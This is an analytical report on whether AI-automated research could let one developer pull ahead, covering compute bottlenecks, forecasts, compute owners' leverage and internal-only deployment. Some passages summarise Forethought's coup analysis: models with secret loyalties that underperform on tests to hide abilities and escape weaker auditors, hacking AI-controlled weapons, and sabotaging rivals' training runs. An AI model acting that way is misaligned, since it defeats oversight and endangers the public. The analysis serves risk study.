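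Research also needs compute, so making researchers 2.5 times as productive doesn't make research 2.5 times as fast. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that raises the productivity gain to the power of 0.55, which makes research about 1.7 times as fast if compute is unchanged. METR's assessment implies a similar speed-up of 1.6, although Kwa's estimate is for the second quarter of 2026 and METR's is for October.

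Counts of code may have become less useful since then. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. This would be a 6.7-fold gain in productivity by Kwa's formula and a speed-up of about 2.8 times by Greenblatt's, which is at the very top of METR's range. Either much of the new code adds little, or Anthropic now counts code differently.

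Asking staff is no better. METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and question framing. People are also bad at judging their own speed. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

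## Whether AI research needs more compute or only better researchers

AI can write the code for an experiment much faster than a person, but a developer still has to run the experiment on chips. If progress keeps requiring more or larger experiments, a developer whose AI improves itself will keep needing more compute, and compute owners will keep some leverage over that developer. That leverage weakens if better researchers can make the same progress with the developer's existing chips.

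### The ceiling on what extra researchers can add

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between experimental compute *K* and research labour *L*, which can come from people or AI. (Tadepalli's σ measured substitution between research tasks instead.) A standard formula for research output *R* is

*R* = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

When *K* = *L* = 1, output *R* is also 1. AI then multiplies labour *L* while compute *K* stays fixed. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows and output approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ). When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 2. When σ is 0.8, ρ is −¼ and the ceiling is 2⁴, or 16.

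| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No ceiling |

Doubling the compute doubles the ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the weights, which are equal here only for simplicity. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling would be 1.25 if compute had a weight of 0.8, and 5 if it had a weight of 0.2.

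A ceiling would stop the software feedback loop from sustaining itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for explosive progress on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, *r* must exceed 1, the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, *r* must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off the explosion.

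### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and a company reacts by using much more compute per employee, compute and labour are good substitutes. In their model,

ln(*K* ÷ *L*) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant.

When wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 0.5 uses 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and one with a σ of 2.58 uses six times as much.

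They applied this to DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their headcounts came from the data company PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages came from company accounts where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Compute prices came from cloud rental rates. They had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

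Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. They then tried a version in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its best model. If the final training run becomes ten times larger, each of these experiments needs ten times as much compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

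The two versions are based on different interpretations of the same history. The price of computation fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests staff could not replace them.

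There is a good statistical reason to doubt the baseline. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should have left the estimate of σ roughly unchanged, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. But the frontier-scale version has worse data. It assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, which implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

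The assumed ratio also looks doubtful. Epoch AI's figures imply that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other development as on final training runs. This would affect σ only if the assumed ratio was off by a different factor in different years.

Even the baseline estimate depends on the method used to measure compute prices. With a different method, σ fell to 0.89, and a value below 1 implies a ceiling on output. With equal weights, that ceiling would be more than 300 times the starting output, so a developer might not notice it for years. All the estimates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so they may not apply to a developer whose research labour suddenly grows a hundredfold.

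Nobody seems to have published a better direct estimate since. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive in September 2026. They suggest that developers randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get, perhaps using AI labour to save money, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. A doubling might be too small to give a clear answer. If labour and compute have equal weights, twice the labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if σ is 2.58, and few managers could tell these apart. A tenfold increase in AI labour would make the difference much clearer.

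### What developers spend on research compute

Developers spend heavily on experiments, as their accounts and press reports about them show.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two | Final training runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Unknown |
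| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

Epoch AI based the OpenAI figures on documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of that year. The Anthropic figures also come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, published their spending when they sold shares in January 2026. The last column comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which uses slightly different periods for the Chinese companies.

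Some of the remaining R&D compute went to producing training data or unreleased models rather than to experiments. The figures also measure dollars, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final training run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its use of inference grew even faster, making the split between R&D and inference roughly even that year.

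Spending shares give a rough idea of what a little more compute is worth. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company minimising its costs spends so that the last dollar on each input brings the same amount of progress. An input's share of research spending then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company gets 1% more of that input. Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion in 2025 on everything except compute. Even if all of that had paid for researchers, compute would have been 59% of research spending. On that reasoning, 1% more compute would have raised Anthropic's research effort by about 0.6%, and 1% more labour by about 0.4%. This shows that compute was very valuable at the time, but not whether a huge increase in labour could replace it.

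Automated AI researchers need chips both to run and to do experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, so it may still have been small. AI 2027 forecast that a leading developer with automated research would use 5–10% of its compute to run the AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. If that is right, a developer will run short of chips for experiments long before it runs short of chips to run the researchers.

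### Smaller experiments

Developers already save compute by testing ideas on small models first. If an experiment at a thousandth of frontier scale reliably predicts the result at full scale, the same chips can test 1,000 ideas instead of one. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed saving changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller tests.

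Small tests can also miss the most useful ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the efficiency study that Tadepalli cited, found that most gains since 2012 depended on scale. For example, replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, which underlies today's language models, helped much more in bigger models. So did a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data.

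*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes such gains as a multiplier that grows with total compute. An idea might do nothing at a small scale, double efficiency with 1,000 times as much compute, and quadruple it with a million times as much. A researcher who tested the idea only at the small scale would discard it.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute makes efficiency gains harder to discover and to use. Developers that kept building bigger models became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those working at small scale gained only about as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

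Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability equals its training compute *T* multiplied by either *T* or the quality of its algorithms *A*, whichever is smaller. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. With *A* at 1,000, doubling *T* would quadruple capability.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this dependence on scale may arise partly because researchers expect models to get bigger. But nobody knows how many ideas would work well with a fixed supply of chips.

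### Choosing experiments better

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can get more out of each experiment. The test separates choosing experiments from programming. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results but never writes the code. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment on a single H100 and reports back. The eight tasks include choosing training data, adapting existing models and making a model resist hostile prompts.

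Each run allows 40 hours of chip time over at most five days. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and gave them the same budgets and programmer. They compared models with the best human attempt at each task. If that attempt took 40 chip-hours to reach its final score and a model reached the same score in 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one task, but leaving that task out for all models barely changes the result. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

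A higher multiplier works like extra compute in the formula for research output. With σ at 0.5, multiplying effective compute by 2.3 raises the ceiling from 2 to 4.6. Better choices could therefore relieve a shortage of chips even if labour and compute are poor substitutes. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months. If large-scale research followed the same trend, a developer would gain experimental capacity faster from better models than from new data centres.

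That is a big extrapolation from tasks that use one chip and have a quick, clear score. Developers often have to invent their own measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of the earlier Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The multiplier also measures time saved on a single chip, whereas a large developer runs many experiments at once. A model that learns quickly from one result at a time may help less with planning a hundred in parallel.

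The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models have mostly become faster at reaching results that experts can reach. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in the experts' submissions.

TasteVal also gives the model its research problem, and choosing the problem may be harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Fable 5 is older than Opus 5.5 and the test had only 92 pairs, but the result suggests that AI is weaker at deciding what to study than at designing the next experiment.

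One part of TasteVal comes close to directly measuring whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It then used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently, though the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement, and the total cost rose by 53%. Extra thinking may well replace some experiments, but probably not cheaply yet.

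### Predicting results and cheaper training

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. They compared the models' accuracy with that of a simple baseline, which guesses that each score will match the previous one, and with the best accuracy that random variation allows. The best models have closed about half the gap between the two, and at the current rate they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Even then, developers may most need to run the experiments with surprising results, which are the hardest to predict.

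Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If an improvement halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. But developers usually use the saved compute to train a better model. Whitfill and Wu note that the number of frontier-scale experiments then stays the same, because the improvement helps the experiments and the final training run equally. More efficient training therefore removes the compute limit on research only if researchers can keep learning from models well below the frontier.

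### Which actors gain

Suppose AI has given a developer 100 times its original research labour, and a compute owner then takes away half the chips the developer uses for experiments. With equal weights, research output falls by 50% if σ is 0.5, by 29% if σ is 1 and by 3% if σ is 2.58. A low σ therefore gives the owner a lot of leverage over the developer's research, at least while replacement chips are hard to find.

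A low σ would also let rivals with more chips keep up. At a σ of 0.5, a rival with twice the original compute and researchers would match a developer with unlimited AI labour but no extra compute. Google would gain most, since it owns many chips and has a leading laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to keep renting more capacity to benefit fully from their automated researchers.

If σ is above 1, or if AI keeps getting better at choosing experiments, the developer with the best models gains instead. It could speed up its research without renting more chips, so a supplier's refusal to expand would hurt it less. But it would still depend on the chips it already rents, because its AI researchers run on them. If an owner took away half its research chips, the developer would lose half its AI labour as well as half its experiments, and its research output would fall by about half whatever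 the value of σ. It could offset some of that loss by moving chips from serving customers to research, but it would lose revenue.

Copying the leader is also more worthwhile when experiments are expensive. Denain and Wu reason that a follower that learns which ideas worked can skip most of the failures and use more of its R&D compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits this, with 22.6% of its R&D compute going to final runs, but that share drops to about 12% without the company's video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. If followers can copy results cheaply, deployers will soon have other suppliers, even if only a few companies can afford the original research.

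## The argument that the developer with the best model will pull ahead

If better AI researchers can get more out of the chips a developer already has, the first developer to have them could leave its rivals far behind. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. One developer automates AI research before the others.
2. Its progress then speeds up greatly.
3. Rivals cannot copy its gains in time.
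4. It can turn its lead into money, chips or coercive power before others respond.

The leading developers' released models are only a few months apart, so the argument needs a small lead to grow into a large one.

### How a speed-up widens a lead

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its rival when it automates its research, and its progress becomes ten times as fast. The rival continues at the old pace and takes three months to reach the same point. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. If the rival now speeds up tenfold too, it will still reach each new level of ability three months after the leader, but the gap in ability will be ten times as large.

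The rival's supply of chips also matters. The table assumes that a developer's pace is proportional to its chips before and after automation, and that the speed-up is immediate and constant. It gives gaps in months of progress at the leader's pace before automation. The initial gap is three months.

| Speed-up from automation | Rival's chips compared with the leader's | Months until the rival automates | Gap in ability at that point | Gap a year later |
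|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Equal | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 times | Equal | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 times | Half | 6 | 60 | 120 |
| 10 times | Twice | 1.5 | 15 | Rival leads by 105 |
| 50 times | Equal | 3 | 150 | 150 |

A rival with half the leader's chips falls further behind every month, while one with twice the leader's chips overtakes it six weeks after automating AI research. Real differences would be smaller, because doubling the chips would not double the pace of progress.

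### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known version of the argument is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional American developer called OpenBrain, whose competitors start three to nine months behind. AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, three times as fast in January 2027, four times in March and 50 times in September. These multipliers exclude gains from adding chips.

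In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of its AI researcher by September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million people, yet research speeds up only 50-fold because experiments still need chips. The scenario therefore already includes a severe shortage of compute for experiments.

OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute at this stage. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 11% at the end of 2025. If that share grew by a third each year, as in Epoch AI's naive example, it would reach 19% by the end of 2027, so the story's 20% looks reasonable. Government intervention could also help the leader. In one of the story's two endings, the American president makes OpenBrain's domestic rivals sell it most of their chips, which raises its share to 50%.

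Scott Alexander wrote at the time, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that readers might treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, came to expect slower progress. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work, moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 and to the end of 2029 by that August. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

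In 2026 the forecasts moved back to earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when a leading developer would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027.

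Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they interpret as showing that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They consider this five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive model.

Such a surprising result could mean that progress is faster than expected or that the measurement is too high. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration, from AI and everything else, were only 1.3-fold. Lifland and colleagues also extended Anthropic's published automation levels, which gives late 2027, and workers' own estimates of their productivity gains, which gives mid-2028. But both dates rely on self-reported data, so they do little to confirm METR's figure.

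### From a small lead to exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about what a few people could do with such a lead. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, an average speed-up of nine times. If that happened, a developer four months ahead would lead by roughly the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The estimate is fragile because it depends on *r*, for which Davidson and a co-author later gave a very wide range.

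Access to the best models could also narrow inside the leading company. Employees now use these models for their work. If AI replaces those employees, fewer people will need access. The company also has a good safety reason to restrict any model that can design weapons or break into computers. If the chief executive still demanded unrestricted use, one person could direct millions of AI workers while everyone else, including most of the staff, had much weaker models.

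Forethought fears that such a person could have the AI build *secret loyalties* into its successors. A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users but pursues one person's interests. It could deliberately do badly on tests to hide its abilities. If armies later used its successors to control weapons, that person might be able to use those weapons in a coup. Outside auditors might miss the problem because their AI would be less capable than the model they were inspecting.

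This danger would also exist among several equal companies, since executives at any one of them could misuse their position. But competitors with models of similar quality would be better able to audit one another, and governments could buy from more than one of them. Forethought's April 2025 analysis concerns AI far more capable than what existed then, when developers could not have built secret loyalties this sophisticated without being noticed.

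### Whether one developer automates first

So far, at least two companies are automating research at the same time. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that the tenth of its researchers who use internal coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day during the summer of 2026. Anthropic was also handing over more of its research to Claude during that period, and in October the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were nearly level.

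A close race prevents a large gap only if AI research speeds up modestly. A one-month head start is worth 1.7 months of progress at the old pace if research runs 1.7 times as fast, but ten months if it runs ten times as fast.

Gradual automation would help the rival more than sudden automation would. If the leader is working at ten times the old pace and the rival, with slightly worse AI, is already working at five times, the rival covers the original three-month gap in about 18 days. The leader gains six months of progress in that time, instead of the 30 months it would gain if the rival were still working at the old pace. The argument is strongest if automation suddenly becomes much more useful when the last human tasks are automated, and one developer is clearly the first to reach that point.

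Even Kokotajlo allows for several winners. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a future economy directed by the values of "one to 10 minds".

### Whether the speed-up lasts

Returns may diminish because ideas get harder to find or experiments run short of chips. Suppose automation makes research ten times as fast, but the easy improvements run out after 24 months' worth of progress. The leader uses them up in about ten weeks and returns to the old pace. The rival automates three months after the leader and also uses them up in about ten weeks, which brings the gap in ability back to three months. Before then, the leader's advantage was much larger, but the leader would have had to use it quickly.

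Patel expects the gains to continue, partly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. AI was particularly good at well-defined problems that reward persistence and connecting ideas from different fields. Patel thinks much of AI research involves similar problems, since developers want methods that work and often don't need new theory. For example, researchers had most of the ideas behind the transformer before 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that they could have invented it two years earlier.

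The comparison is imperfect because a computer can check a proof with little compute, while testing a training method can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Choosing problems may also be harder than solving them. Patel quotes Toby Ord's view that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions in mathematics, but replies that AI solved one of the field's most famous problems without that ability. This reply is good if a developer's staff can supply the questions, but then the developer has not fully automated its research.

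### Whether rivals can copy the gains

Hiring a competitor's staff becomes less useful when AI does most of the research, because fewer people know how the methods work and what they know goes out of date faster. If research moves ten times faster, a method that reaches a rival after three months is as outdated as a 30-month-old method was at the earlier pace.

Theft may still let a lagging developer catch up. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in *AI 2027*, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method for a superhuman AI researcher developed in the near future, and perhaps the weights too. A thief that got both would erase a 30-month gap in ability at once. But under the table's assumptions, a thief with half the leader's chips would then fall behind by five months of old-pace progress every month. A government that wanted to stay level would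 have to steal repeatedly or obtain more chips.

Forethought considered several reasons the number of frontier developers might grow, including theft, rising profits and cheaper ways to catch up. It judged them weaker than the reasons to expect fewer developers, such as the cost of training and the feedback from automated research. A leader could also make copying harder by lobbying for restrictions on competitors or using its AI to sabotage their training runs.

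### Turning a lead into power

A developer could use its lead within days in ways that need only software, such as selling better models, trading on financial markets or breaking into computers. The drawback of selling the model is that customers and rivals gain some of its abilities. Hacking is probably the fastest way to harm a rival, but it could draw a government response.

Chips, robots and weapons take longer. A new electrical substation takes two to three years, so a developer with a three-month lead could not finish one before its rival matched its current model. The length of the lead matters more here than the difference in ability, because the leader's AI might design an excellent drone in an afternoon, but someone still has to build the factory. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1, but only after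 manufacturers expand production.

A developer would also need years to gain control through economic growth alone. Suppose it produces 1% of a country's output and doubles its production every year, while the rest of the economy grows 3% a year. The developer would take almost seven years to reach half of the country's output. Forethought mentions this route, which it calls outgrowing the state, but leaves it out of its main analysis.

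A faster route is to take over machines that already exist. Armies may put AI in control of drones and robots, and someone with far better hacking tools might seize them. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Whether a seizure would work depends on how many autonomous weapons the army has deployed and whether they all rely on the same software, so Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. It also considers a "rapid, secret build-out" of new forces, but a large factory would be hard to hide and would need materials from many other companies.

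Governments could act before a coup happens. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries to break up the leading company. A government could also demand access to the company's models or take over the project. Doing so might end the company's lead without reducing the concentration of power, because the officials in charge would then control the same AI.

### A developer that rents all its chips

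OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, and Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for those two companies. If a developer that rents its chips pulled far ahead of everyone else, could the owner of the data centre stop it?

The compute owner could cut the power or the network connection within minutes, but it might legally have to wait. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic currently bar giving notice, and they will require 90 days' notice once that ban ends. If research ran ten times as fast, a developer could make as much progress in those 90 days as it previously would have made in 30 months. To act sooner, a seriously alarmed owner would probably have to break the contract or obtain an order from a court or government.

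The developer may also rent chips from several owners. If one of them supplies half the chips and switches them off, a tenfold research speedup would fall to about fivefold, and the developer would still be gaining on a rival that had not automated its research. The owners could stop the developer's research only by acting together, and a government is better placed than any one company to make them do so. Even then, the developer would keep its model's weights if it had a copy elsewhere, and could run the model on far fewer chips.

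The owner would first have to know what its tenant was doing. It can measure how much electricity the tenant uses and how much data enters and leaves the building, but this may reveal little about the work, because automated AI researchers and customer service both run on inference. A tenant that rented more chips while serving fewer customers would be a warning sign, though it might be training a larger model.

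METR had far better access than a compute owner would, and after eleven weeks it still could not say precisely how much Anthropic had sped up. If Anthropic had been working ten times faster, it would have made about two years of progress at its old pace during the assessment. Lorica adds that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not show how useful a model is for more complex work.

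Public disclosure would help. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so the companies that rent compute to it know at least that much. Forethought recommends that developers regularly share information about their models' abilities and how they use their compute. Without a rule requiring this, a private company could keep that information to itself.

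The chip owner might also prefer to leave the chips on. If pulling ahead added $1 trillion to the developer's value, an owner with a 12% stake would gain $120 billion, in addition to its rent. An owner with its own AI laboratory has more reason to object, but it could use its leverage to demand a copy of the model or early access to it. This would bring a second company into the lead but might do little for anyone else. Renting chips makes a runaway developer easier to stop in principle, but the 2026 contracts don't make anyone responsible for watching for one.

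### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters disagree about how likely AI is to speed up its own progress this much in the next few years. The table gives their views from November 2026. Two more sources are *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) and *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Forecaster | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
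| Eli Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion, producing AI better than any human expert | Patel |
| Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher | One in three chance within a year of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | Mowshowitz |
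| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind | About 20% chance of the explosion before 2029, with a median of 2040 for full automation | Patel |

Patel's earlier view was closer to Erdil's. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but changed position over about three months. Progress in mathematics was an important reason, along with the evidence of faster research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintains that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at ordinary jobs as a result. The new forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most other work.

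Erdil mainly disagrees about the software feedback loop, which would have to compress perhaps ten years of progress into six months to produce an explosion. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this, and in conversation put the chance at 10–20% over three years. But Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that even the lower one justified serious planning.

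None of these is a forecast that one developer will pull ahead. An explosion could advance several companies together, and each of the other premises could fail. If Kokotajlo's forecast had a 50% chance of being right, and each of the three remaining premises had a 50% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the whole argument would have a probability of about 6%. Starting from Erdil's 20% would give 2.5%. The 50% chances for the remaining premises are only an illustration, and someone who expected a very sudden speed-up would choose higher probabilities.

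The developer must also keep control of its own AI. Kokotajlo expects that AI with goals its makers did not intend will probably be in charge within a few years unless companies slow down substantially. In that case, the leading developer would gain no leverage from having built the most powerful system in the world.

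## Keeping the best models for internal use

A developer that has a better model than its rivals must decide whether to sell access to it. Selling access brings in money, but serving customers uses chips that could otherwise run research, and rivals can train their own models on the model's outputs. Under *internal-only use*, the developer instead runs the model for its own work, such as designing experiments, and sells customers an older model or nothing.

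### What customers and deployers can withhold

Customers' most obvious source of power over a developer is the revenue they provide. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and Kahn reports that about 80% of it came from businesses that pay according to use. Any of these businesses can cut its spending from one month to the next. Few could hurt Anthropic on their own, but losing many at once would hurt it badly. Customers have less power if investors will cover the developer's costs, or if the developer expects to gain more from research than it loses in sales.

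Customers also show a developer where its models fail. A hospital might discover that a model confuses two drugs with similar names, an error the developer's engineers hadn't thought to test for. If only staff use the best model, the developer loses this feedback on medicine, law and other outside work. It loses less feedback on programming, because its own staff and AI agents regularly use the model to write code.

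A developer's reputation suffers when a public model behaves badly. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often fix problems once they become visible. If a model misbehaves inside the company, no customer sees it or cancels a contract. More may also go wrong internally, because developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change the company's code or launch training runs.

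Finally, releasing a model lets outsiders learn what it can do, because users, researchers, journalists and competitors all test it. A bank can then prepare for better hacking tools, and a government can decide whether it needs new rules. If the developer keeps the model for internal use, outsiders know only what the developer tells them, and customers who have never heard of the model can't demand access to it.

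### Chips for customers or for research

A developer maximising long-run profit should use a chip to serve customers as long as that earns more than the chip is worth in research. The research value is the extra income or advantage the developer expects from better models later, so it is always partly a guess. Rent makes little difference to this choice in the short run, because the developer owes its cloud suppliers much of it either way.

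Suppose a developer rents 100 blocks of 10,000 chips each for a total of $2 billion a month. The first block serving customers earns $100 million a month, and each further block earns $1 million less than the one before, because it serves customers willing to pay less. Research blocks are initially worth the same amounts, so the developer does best by splitting its chips evenly. Now suppose its AI researchers improve, and every research block becomes worth two, four or nine times as much.

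| Value of research compared with the start | Blocks serving customers | Monthly revenue | Revenue minus the $2 billion rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 50 | $3.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 2 times | 33 | $2.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 4 times | 20 | $1.8 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| 9 times | 10 | $1.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |

The customers who pay least lose service first. Once research is worth four times as much, the developer's revenue no longer covers its rent, and it needs savings or investors to make up the difference. At nine times as much, it still serves the customers who pay most. It would stop serving them altogether only if its least useful research block were worth more than $100 million a month.

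The example concerns chips, and a developer decides separately which model to run on them. A chip being used to serve a customer can't run an experiment at the same time, but selling access to a model doesn't use up its weights. A developer short of chips could therefore sell its best model to a few customers at a very high price. It would need another reason to keep the model entirely to itself, such as fear that rivals will copy it or criminals will misuse it.

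Anthropic already seems to value research highly, judging by its accounts. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on running models for customers and $9.7 billion, about 80% of the total, on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Press reports had put the research share at about 60% in 2025, though they may have counted costs differently. Anthropic spent more on research even though each dollar spent on serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue on average. An additional dollar might have brought in much less, however. Spending on serving customers still rose 135% in a year.

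### Gwern Branwen's argument

In January 2025 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that reasoning models might be worth more to their developer as a source of training data than as products. Branwen wrote that "much of the point of a model like o1 is not to deploy it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, eventually solved a problem, the company could remove the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model, o3, on what was left. This is amplification and distillation, and it doesn't require releasing o1 to customers.

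Branwen gave several reasons why a developer might keep its best model for internal use rather than sell it. Few users will pay far more for a slightly better answer, but the developer can use that answer to improve every later model. Waiting to sell also gives the developer time to make the model cheaper to run. If the best version costs 1,000 times as much to run as an ordinary model, the developer can train new models on its output until one of the same quality costs only 100 times as much, then ten times, and eventually no more than the ordinary model. Branwen was mildly surprised that OpenAI had sold o1-pro, the most expensive version of o1, at all. Selling it probably brought in little training data, because OpenAI did not train on business customers' conversations unless they agreed.

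On this view, outsiders might never see many of the models between one product and the next. They would see electricity and chips going into a data centre, and a smarter model coming out a few months later.

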